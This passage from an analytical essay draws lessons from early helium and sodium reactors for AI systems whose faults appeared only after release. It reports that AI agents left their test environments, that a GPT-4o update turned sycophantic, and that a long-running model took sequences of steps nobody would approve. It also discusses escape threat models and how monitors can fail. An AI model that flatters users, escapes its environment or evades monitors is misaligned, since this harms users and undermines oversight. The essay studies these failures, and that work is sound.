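Touran's other lesson is to leave out parts that can break off. Lochbaum argues that Fermi 1 had probably never needed its flow guides, because workers removed them before restarting the plant. That conclusion is too strong, whether they removed the whole guides or, according to the monthly reports, only the zirconium plates. In 1959 it was sensible to want protection against a critical mass forming under the core, because EBR-I's core, which had melted in 1955, was too small to show how fuel would collect in a larger one. By 1969 project staff knew that the plates came loose, so removing them was the better choice even if they would have helped in a meltdown.

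### Circulators without water

Moses, who had worked on regulating Fort St. Vrain in the 1980s, told the NRC in 2006 that the plant's main moisture problem came from the circulators' water-lubricated bearings and the complicated helium seals around them. He expected the next helium reactors to use either oil-lubricated bearings, as Peach Bottom had, or magnetic bearings like those in natural gas pipeline compressors. A magnetic bearing holds the shaft in a magnetic field, so it has no liquid to leak.

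HTR-10, a small helium reactor that has run in China since 2000, uses magnetic bearings. Beck and Pincock listed these bearings and Fort St. Vrain's leaks among 68 lessons for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a planned American helium reactor. By 2019 Turk and colleagues were also advising designers to avoid oil-based lubricants in helium reactors. But this doesn't prove that HTR-10's designers chose magnetic bearings because of Fort St. Vrain. There are other reasons to avoid lubricants, including the oil leaks at Peach Bottom.

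Water can still get into a helium reactor with different bearings. Turk and colleagues call moisture "a reoccurring problem" in helium reactors and want designs that can tolerate it. Moses thought the greatest risk came during shutdown, when water can soak into the graphite and insulation unnoticed. He advised against relying on a purification system like Fort St. Vrain's, because such systems typically treat only about 0.3 per cent of the helium flow and a large leak overwhelms them. He wanted moisture detectors where leaks are most likely and stainless steel for the small helium lines, which had rusted at Fort St. Vrain.

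Moses also gave an example of a designer wrongly assuming that a part would stay dry. In the late 1980s a reactor vendor proposed an alloy for the hottest part of a new helium reactor's steam generator. The alloy was prone to cracking when wet, but the vendor said this did not matter because the section would contain only dry steam. Somebody then asked how long the section would be flooded during shutdowns, and the answer was about 5,000 hours over the plant's life. Moses thought that was plenty of time for cracks to start.

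Cracked steam headers ended Fort St. Vrain's operation. Moses attributed the cracks to vibration and repeated heating of metal with unusually coarse grains, and thought the plant might have lasted much longer if its builders had insisted on finer grains. But coarse grains help an alloy resist slow stretching at high temperature, as Turk and colleagues explain, so a designer who specifies finer grains to prevent cracking may make the metal more likely to stretch.

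### A research licence that produced little research

Fort St. Vrain was also supposed to provide data for its successors. The AEC licensed it under Section 104(b) of the Atomic Energy Act, which covered research and development. The law required the Commission to impose only "the minimum amount" of regulation needed to meet its obligations. At first the AEC expected to convert such licences into ordinary commercial ones once a type of reactor had proved its practical value. Congress dropped the practical-value test in 1970, while Fort St. Vrain was under construction, and the plant kept its research licence to the end.

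The reasonable bargain was that the owner would get more freedom than other power companies, and the designer would collect information that would help with the next reactor. Moses found that the effort to collect useful information had largely failed for the physics of the core.

General Atomic ran the start-up tests and reported the results as the rules required, but only as lists of calculated and measured values. It didn't explain how it had obtained either set of values or how it accounted for the differences. The chapter on nuclear design in the plant's safety analysis had little to do with the methods the company actually used. General Atomic's design reports for each new load of fuel were proprietary, and the NRC never received them. Moses contrasts this with Yankee Rowe, another demonstration plant, whose start-up reports were extremely detailed.

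In 1967 and 1968, AEC reviewers requested more information about the nuclear design methods, and the applicant promised to supply it. The AEC later granted the operating licence without following up. There was a similar lapse with the core reactivity curve that the plant adopted after the 1974 leak. General Atomic produced the curve, a plant safety committee that included a General Atomic employee reviewed it, and it went to an NRC regional office, but nobody sent it on to the specialists at headquarters.

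The consequences became clear in the late 1980s, when the Department of Energy asked the NRC for an early opinion on the Modular HTGR, a smaller helium reactor. In its draft evaluation of March 1989, the NRC found "a paucity of relevant experimental data" and too little documented analysis of the existing data. The department had to add reactor physics to its research plans. Moses wrote the technical review behind that finding, so he is not an independent witness to it, but he was well placed to know what he had been unable to use.

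His complaint is compatible with the favourable verdict on the physics in *Physics testing at Fort St. Vrain*. A prediction can agree closely with a measurement because the method is good or because two errors cancel. The plant's operators can be content in either case, but someone designing a core of a different shape needs to know which it was, and so needs to see the calculations as well as the results.

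The most striking gap concerns water. Few reactors can have had more water in their helium than Fort St. Vrain, yet Moses wrote in 2006 that there were still no good experiments on how water affects such a core at its working temperature. The leaks could not have replaced a proper experiment, because nobody controlled how much water entered or where it settled, but better records might have given later analysts data to check their calculations against.

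Knowledge was also lost when exceptions to inspection rules went unrecorded. In 1981 a contractor, ASTA, advised the NRC that visual checks of the outer covers on the openings in Fort St. Vrain's vessel would not satisfy the engineering code. The NRC accepted the checks anyway and did not record its reasons. General Atomic later argued that the chance of such a covered opening failing was one in ten million a year, the accepted figure for a water-cooled reactor's vessel. But that figure applies only to vessels that receive the inspections Fort St. Vrain had been excused from. The mistake had little effect on safety, since the helium carried less than a hundredth of the radioactivity assumed in the accident analysis. It would matter much more if someone reused the figure in another plant's safety case.

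The NRC has since tried to recover what it can of this knowledge, though it can't recover measurements that nobody made. Moses's paper was one of three that it commissioned from experienced specialists to pass on what they knew about helium reactors. A later programme gathered the NRC's licensing records on Fermi 1 and other sodium-cooled designs for its staff to use when reviewing new applications.

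Moses did not think reviewers had fully absorbed the lesson either. In his experience, NRC staff looking at a new reactor often failed to ask what they would need to measure to show that it was running safely, and how. He had seen this in early reviews of the Modular HTGR and of two sodium-cooled designs.

### Whether the designs died too soon

Matthew Wald argues in an essay for the *Breakthrough Journal* that the greater mistake was to stop developing these reactors. He thinks the trouble at both Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain came more from materials and equipment than from reactor physics, and that engineers could have fixed it. Water-cooled reactors had such problems too. They commonly produced around 60 per cent of their possible output in their early days, and after decades of practice they average over 90 per cent. Wald thinks the right response to Fort St. Vrain was to "try again with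 a better helium circulator". Because nobody did, the United States had no mature reactor of either type ready when demand for nuclear power returned.

Wald recognises why this happened. The costs of a first unit fall on the people who own it or buy its electricity, while the benefits go to whoever builds later ones. Customers of Public Service Company of Colorado were paying for the investment through their bills, electricity demand was weak, natural gas was available, and state officials pressed the company to give up on the plant. Closing it spared those customers an expense but deprived everyone else of the technology.

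He gives no figure for the expense, but it can be roughly estimated. Fort St. Vrain produced 14.6 per cent of its possible output over its ten commercial years. At 60 per cent, it would have produced the equivalent of about 1,650 more days at full power. General Atomic's analysts put the cost of a lost day at about $100,000 in 1976, which makes the shortfall about $165 million at that year's prices. This estimate doesn't separate what customers paid from what the company's shareholders paid, but it is still a lot to ask of one state's households for the sake of future reactors elsewhere.

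Wald's account also makes the owner look hastier than it was. He writes that the company gave up after 18 months, in 1988, but the NRC lists the plant as operating from 1974 to 1989. Fifteen years is a fair trial for a single plant. Its remaining faults were expensive to fix, since the circulators were built into the bottom of the reactor vessel and the steam headers needed replacing. Wald shifts between wanting somebody to nurture the existing project and wanting a second attempt with better equipment. The case for a second attempt is much stronger.

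The burden on customers is not a reason to reject that second attempt if somebody else pays for it. Wald would give the federal government more responsibility, and it has since moved in this direction, promising more than $1.2 billion in 2020 to X-energy, which is developing a helium-cooled reactor. He adds that the government should consider such a project finished when the design succeeds commercially, not when the first unit goes critical.

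Longer operation would not necessarily have produced more knowledge. Fort St. Vrain ran for fifteen years, but its core physics was still of little use to the designers of the Modular HTGR. Yankee Rowe's detailed start-up reports show that a demonstration plant can produce a proper record early in its life if someone requires it.

Wald is less convincing about Fermi 1. Engineers had applied its main lesson to other reactors by 1973, and Americans continued to gain experience with sodium at EBR-II and the FFTF for years afterwards. The country lacked a commercial sodium-cooled plant that ran well, and an aging Fermi 1 with new fuel might not have become one.

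### The new plants in late 2026

In November 2026, the NRC issued a construction permit for four of X-energy's Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical works in Seadrift, Texas. The permit was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026) calls the plant the first advanced nuclear plant approved for construction at an American industrial site. Each reactor would generate 80 megawatts of electricity, so the four together would nearly match Fort St. Vrain's output.

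The Xe-100 builds on the most successful part of the earlier helium reactors, their coated fuel particles. The coating on each particle holds in radioactive products up to very high temperatures, and X-energy expects this to justify an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for an ordinary plant. World Nuclear News describes the fuel but not the circulators or any protection against moisture. Magnetic bearings would follow the advice given since Fort St. Vrain, but moisture could still get in, because the plant will supply steam to Dow and water will therefore be close to the helium.

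X-energy based its reactor's main design criteria on general guidance for reactors that don't use ordinary water as coolant, according to the NRC. Old lessons are most likely to reach a new design through such guidance, but broad lessons carry over better than detailed ones. For example, a general criterion can require two ways of shutting a reactor down, but it is less likely to limit how much boric oxide the backup system's boron balls may contain.

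The reactors will need an operating licence as well as the permit before Dow can run them. The Supreme Court upheld the same two-step procedure for Fermi 1. Dow has not yet decided to build. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and start-up would come early in the next decade. Wald hoped that Dow might be more patient than a power company because it has plenty of money and no state commission to answer to. He may be right, but a Dow vice president told World Nuclear News that the company would first weigh competitiveness and whether it could afford the capital.

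TerraPower's Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled fast reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, with molten-salt tanks to store its heat, is further along. Official construction began in April 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). In September its main contractor, Bechtel, withdrew from the next phase, though it will stay to complete a building for testing and loading sodium. TerraPower still aims to put the plant into service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026).

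A Bechtel spokeswoman described Natrium's construction permit as the first for a commercial reactor in the United States not cooled by ordinary water. Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain both sold electricity, so this is true only if their research licences mean they don't count as commercial. News reports of the split did not mention Natrium's fuel inlets. TerraPower has probably kept inlets that nothing can seal, a precaution already universal in 1973, but these still allow the smaller blockages that worried Fontana and colleagues.

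Both companies are going straight to a full-size plant. Kairos Power, which is developing a reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt, is building up to one in smaller steps. *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes these steps.

| Unit | What it is | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ETU 1.0 | Full-scale model of the Hermes reactor, heated by electricity | More than 2,000 hours of pumping salt; practice in making the salt and parts |
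| ETU 2.0 | Non-nuclear unit | To try out modular construction |
| ETU 3 | Reduced-scale model of the space around the Hermes 2 reactor | To test concrete shielding and remote maintenance; operator training |
| Hermes 1 | Low-power reactor that will not generate electricity, under construction | To provide lessons for Hermes 2 |
| Hermes 2 | Demonstration plant; ground broken April 2026 | To lead to commercial plants |

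An electrically heated model can reveal some of the faults in this history. Flowing coolant alone can tear off a badly fixed plate or push water past a shaft seal, and engineers can open a model that has never held fuel without wearing much radiation protection. Fort St. Vrain's hot tests without fuel exposed the cracked water wheels. A model is less suited to finding slow deterioration, because two thousand hours of testing is only about 83 days. The crystals in Fort St. Vrain's hoppers had another nine years to grow after the staff first found them.

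Kairos also broke ground for Hermes 2 while Hermes 1 was still under construction, so it may pour the concrete for Hermes 2 before it learns some of the lessons from running Hermes 1. The AEC's safeguards committee had the same difficulty in 1956, when it wanted results from EBR-II before Fermi 1 started up.

Wald calls Kairos's approach atypical, but small test reactors have since become more common. Patel (2026) reports in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* that five had gone critical under a federal pilot programme by August 2026, the latest being Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas. Going critical is an early step, however, and Fort St. Vrain's control rods first stuck eight years after it did so.

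## AI systems whose early use showed what testing had missed

AI developers also release systems with no operating record of their own. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own. Several developers have published accounts of faults that their tests missed and that were discovered only in use. These accounts don't show how often this happens, because developers can choose not to disclose faults.

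### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Developers train a model on text and then adjust it with further training, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage. OpenAI first gives the model good answers to imitate. The model then writes its own answers, and reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's behaviour depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

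OpenAI then evaluates the result in several ways. Offline evaluations score the model on fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics, coding and conversation, without involving users. Safety evaluations mostly check whether a malicious user could get harmful help from the model. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and asks people inside and outside the company to try to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming). Experienced employees talk to the model and judge how it comes across. Finally, OpenAI releases the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings and usage with those of everyone else.

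In early 2025, failing some of these tests could not block a launch. OpenAI would not release a model that failed the main safety evaluations, but it used its measurements of deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress.

After release, developers watch usage figures, ratings and complaints. If something is wrong, they can return to an earlier version of the model or, more quickly, change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places before each user's conversation.

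Developers can also learn from their own staff's use of a model before releasing it. According to *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments, and OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model over behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

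About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April, OpenAI began giving them an updated version of GPT-4o, a model it had launched the previous May. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers.

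The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly for users' mental health.

The offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. No pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy.

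A few people were uneasy about the update, but all the numbers were favourable, and OpenAI had to decide whether the unease was reason enough to hold it back. OpenAI released the update and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked because they counted thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. OpenAI noted that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. If users liked being agreed with, their ratings would have pushed the model towards flattery in training and then raised its score for flattery in the test.

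The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI's early explanation, published on 2 May, was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The explanation was tentative because it came only days after the withdrawal.

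OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned an optional early trial for volunteers in some cases, and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions. It had not announced this update because it thought the change too subtle, and it promised to announce small updates in future. OpenAI admitted that its evaluations would never catch everything. It had also been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where flattery is a much more serious fault than in a reply to a recipe request.

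### Anthropic's three bugs of August 2025

Faults in the computers and software that run a well-tested model can still make it give bad answers. McAllister (2025), in Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, traced a month of complaints about Claude to three separate bugs of this kind.

The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had set up for a forthcoming version, which could take in much longer texts. At first the bug affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, and the share rose. It reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A user whose request had gone to the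 wrong server was likely to be sent back there, so the same people repeatedly got bad answers. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

The second bug was a wrong setting on some of the Google-made chips that Anthropic uses. From 25 August, it occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.

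The third bug affected how the software chose each token. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks at random from the likeliest, usually those that together account for at least 99 per cent of the probability. Some steps in this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from the list. Engineers had worked around one symptom in December 2024, but removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens quickly. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

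Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rare fault can also be hard to see in a test score. Suppose a model normally gets 80 per cent of an evaluation's 1,000 questions right. A fault that ruined 0.8 per cent of the answers would lower the score by about 0.6 points, whereas chance makes such a score vary by about 1.3 points. A fault that ruined 16 per cent would lower it by about 13 points, but only if the evaluation ran on the affected servers.

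User reports were confusing too, because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic's privacy rules also restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not sent as feedback, so engineers often could not see the bad answers.

Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, thirty days after the bug appeared, and finished deploying the fix everywhere on 18 September. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped engineers find the bugs.

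Anthropic replaced the faulty shortcut with a slightly slower exact calculation. It also added a check for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. The criticism is reasonable because dropping the most probable token is a clear error that a program can check for. But the fault was so intermittent that a unit test would have had to run under many conditions to catch it.

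### Grok's old instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI blamed a software update that it had installed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The update accidentally added a set of discarded instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off on X that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

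To find the cause, xAI's engineers tried removing parts of Grok's instructions. They blamed three passages. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. With these in place, Grok tended to echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

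xAI says that it normally tests a new language model alone, then connects it to Grok and tests the complete bot, system prompt included. The language model had not changed on 7 July, however, and xAI did not say which of these tests, if any, it had run on the update. Its account therefore explains how the fault arose much better than how it got through.

xAI's explanation may also be incomplete, because it did not cover a revision to Grok's published instructions that PolitiFact reported xAI had made over the 4 July weekend. In May, Grok had already brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted, and in February users had found that someone had manipulated its answers so that it would not name Musk as a source of misinformation.

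xAI deleted the old instructions, reorganised the code, and tested Grok again on simulated versions of the threads that had set it off. It also published the new system prompt and said it had added monitoring and pre-release checks, but gave few details of them.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic published a much fuller account of these problems than of the earlier ones. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April, attributed the decline to three changes in the software around the model.

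| Change | In use | Testing beforehand | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Evaluations showed slightly poorer results and much shorter waits | Answers seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | Forgetful, repetitive work |
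| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of tests showed no decline | Poorer code |

Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the effort setting controls how much it writes. High effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared to have frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its tests had correctly shown that medium effort would be a little worse, but the company misjudged what users wanted. It told them how to change the setting back, but most didn't.

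The second change contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, to save time and cost. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The deletions also stopped the software from reusing stored work, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

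Reviewers were unlikely to see this bug in ordinary use because it affected only sessions that had been left idle. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was a system prompt instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop, and the company withdrew the instruction immediately.

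The three changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints lasted six weeks (InfoQ, 2026). On 14 April Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, had responded to some of the criticism by pointing to deliberate changes in how much the model reasoned, including the medium setting. Later that month Fortune (2026) criticised Anthropic for responding slowly to complaints. The company rejected suggestions that it had not been open about the problems.

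Anthropic decided to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers have. It would run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and any change that might make the model less capable would go through a trial period and then a gradual release. As an experiment, it also gave its automated reviewer the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single trial on a bug engineers already knew about, and Opus 4.7 came out only after they had fixed it.

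### A habit that spread between models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was almost harmless, and it was the slowest of these problems to be discovered. No drop in test scores had drawn attention to it.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked them to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch. The numbers did not look alarming, and the company did not find the cause until months later.

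Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time staff noticed that they were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality had scored the answers with creatures higher. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using that personality, but mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate when it was not. The company thinks the habit spread partly because it trained models on text its models had written, so each round of training could reinforce the habit.

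OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company added an instruction there to suppress the goblins.

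## How far the reactor record applies to new AI systems

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are about weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international agreements and domestic safety regulation. Only the last topic has much to do with power plants. Critics of the analogy object that AI has countless uses, is hard to detect and develops quickly. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where it doesn't hold, because it helps to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

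*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of the most advanced AI, calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it covers. It compares a reactor meltdown with an AI system taking control from people, but says the sources and likelihood of the AI disaster are less clear. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says companies must make AI "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk people accept from reactors, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. SL-1, Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain ran for far too short a time to confirm a risk that low.

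AI company heads also fear a disaster that would turn people against AI, according to a report in The Economist relayed in Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nuclear power is the right comparison for AI accidents. They write that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, and that the harm from an unsafe power station falls mainly on its neighbours, which produced a backlash that severely limited the industry. The three reactors are poor evidence of a backlash, however, since Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain closed mainly for lack of money.

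### Release as a way to learn

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers need to release AI systems to learn how to make later ones safe. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last. It used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to ones that changed the world, so developers could only rehearse, by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. That is why it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model.

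OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument, based on the company's trouble with a model built to work alone for long periods. It argues that because tests never perfectly match real use, a developer should first let a few people use a model under close monitoring. If something goes wrong, the developer should pause access and turn the failures into new tests and safeguards before giving more people access.

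Harvey Brooks made nearly the same argument for a prototype in 1956, and the reactor record partly supports it. Experience at Peach Bottom helped Fort St. Vrain with its fuel but not with its new circulators. OpenAI similarly concedes that lessons from earlier AI models or training methods are useful but not definitive for later ones.

People can also run a system for years without learning what they need to know. SL-1's crews repeatedly saw control rods stick and kept running the reactor. OpenAI responded better to problems with its long-running model, because it suspended access and rebuilt its safeguards before restoring limited access. OpenAI's argument supports a small, closely watched release much more strongly than an immediate release to everyone. A company that earns money from wide release has a reason to overlook that difference. Justice Douglas expected the money already spent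 on Fermi 1 to influence its regulators in a similar way.

### Failures that allow no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this way of learning will fail for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They reason that developers can study an AI safely only while it is too weak to overpower them, and must then apply what they learned to one that is strong enough. That requires a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more capable. Nobody can fully test such a theory in advance, because a laboratory cannot convincingly fake a real opportunity to escape. A mistake in the first true test could therefore kill everyone.

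A participant in the exchange at *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* contrasted situations in which people can learn from failures with one in which failure "kills the observer". Even if AI develops gradually from the first kind of situation to the second, people still have to extrapolate from one to the other.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of Mars Observer, a space probe that cost $813 million. Controllers lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Fort St. Vrain also had slow leaks, but its staff could open the plant and inspect it.

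Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that developers must get alignment (making an AI pursue what they intend) right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier failures. Christiano, whom a commenter quotes in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, thinks developers can learn a great deal by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, because their argument requires only that what developers learn beforehand may not be enough.

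SL-1 supports both sides of the dispute about superintelligence. The crews learned nothing from lifting rods by hand about what happened beyond the critical point, because a normal lift stopped well short of it. But engineers did know, because they had explored the dangerous region at small scale and from a safe distance in the BORAX-I tests. Much of the dispute is over whether AI developers can run an equivalent experiment. Even a good small experiment may be a poor guide to a larger system, as EBR-I's football-sized core was to Fermi 1.

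The book also compares AI with nuclear reactors whose behaviour was hard to understand at the time, according to *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The comparison fits Fort St. Vrain's shifting core, though the plant's designers predicted its nuclear physics very well.

All three reactor failures support the claim that new systems fail in unexpected ways. None came close to causing a disaster from which society could not recover, so they provide no evidence about whether an AI's first serious failure would be one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of the argument. Transformer reports that he thinks problems are especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, because they will then have many more possible actions, including deception.

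### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that developers cannot identify all the risks of an AI system before people use it, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up, warns against "the false comfort of prediction".

Their best example is a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In testing, the tool was therefore using information that hospitals would not have when they needed the prediction.

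Narayanan and Kapoor think the way organisations normally adopt technology provides protection. They expect that an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that people would shut down and redesign one that misread its instructions. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

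Resilience limited the harm at all three reactors, but much of that resilience existed because engineers had predicted an accident and prepared for it. Fermi 1 had a containment building because its designers had worried about a melted core, although they had not anticipated the loose plate that caused the accident. Prediction also helps with ordinary faults. Anyone who had checked when each of the sepsis tool's inputs became available could have found the error before a hospital bought the tool.

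The idea that systems prove themselves in minor tasks first has two weaknesses. Success in an easy test may not carry over to harder tasks, as with the short drop tests of Fort St. Vrain's control rods. AI companies also already use their new models for important work, building the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and focus less on its use inside the companies that develop it.

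### What carries over

The reactor record applies most clearly to how people design safeguards and respond to trouble. Parts that work well alone can combine badly. At Fort St. Vrain, nobody had considered how the chlorides in one material might affect the steel cables nearby. Similarly, each change in OpenAI's April 2025 update had looked beneficial by itself. The problem is harder with a model that works alone for days. OpenAI found that each step the model took could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something no one would have approved. OpenAI now uses a monitor that examines the sequence and can pause the work.

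OpenAI says it borrowed the idea of layered defences from aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving cars. It uses several safeguards, so that an accident could happen only if all of them failed. As with the alarms on Fort St. Vrain's circulators, how much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one bad action in ten and their misses are independent, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one bad action in 50 is of a kind that none of them can recognise, at least twenty times as many get through.

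At Fort St. Vrain, moisture impaired both the control rods and the boron balls that served as their backup. Similarly, a monitor built from the same AI model it monitors might share that model's blind spots. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same concern about whole industries, because if many products use one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. They compare this with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

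AI staff, like reactor staff, can miss a warning because it looks ordinary, as Anthropic at first did with the complaints about Claude Code.

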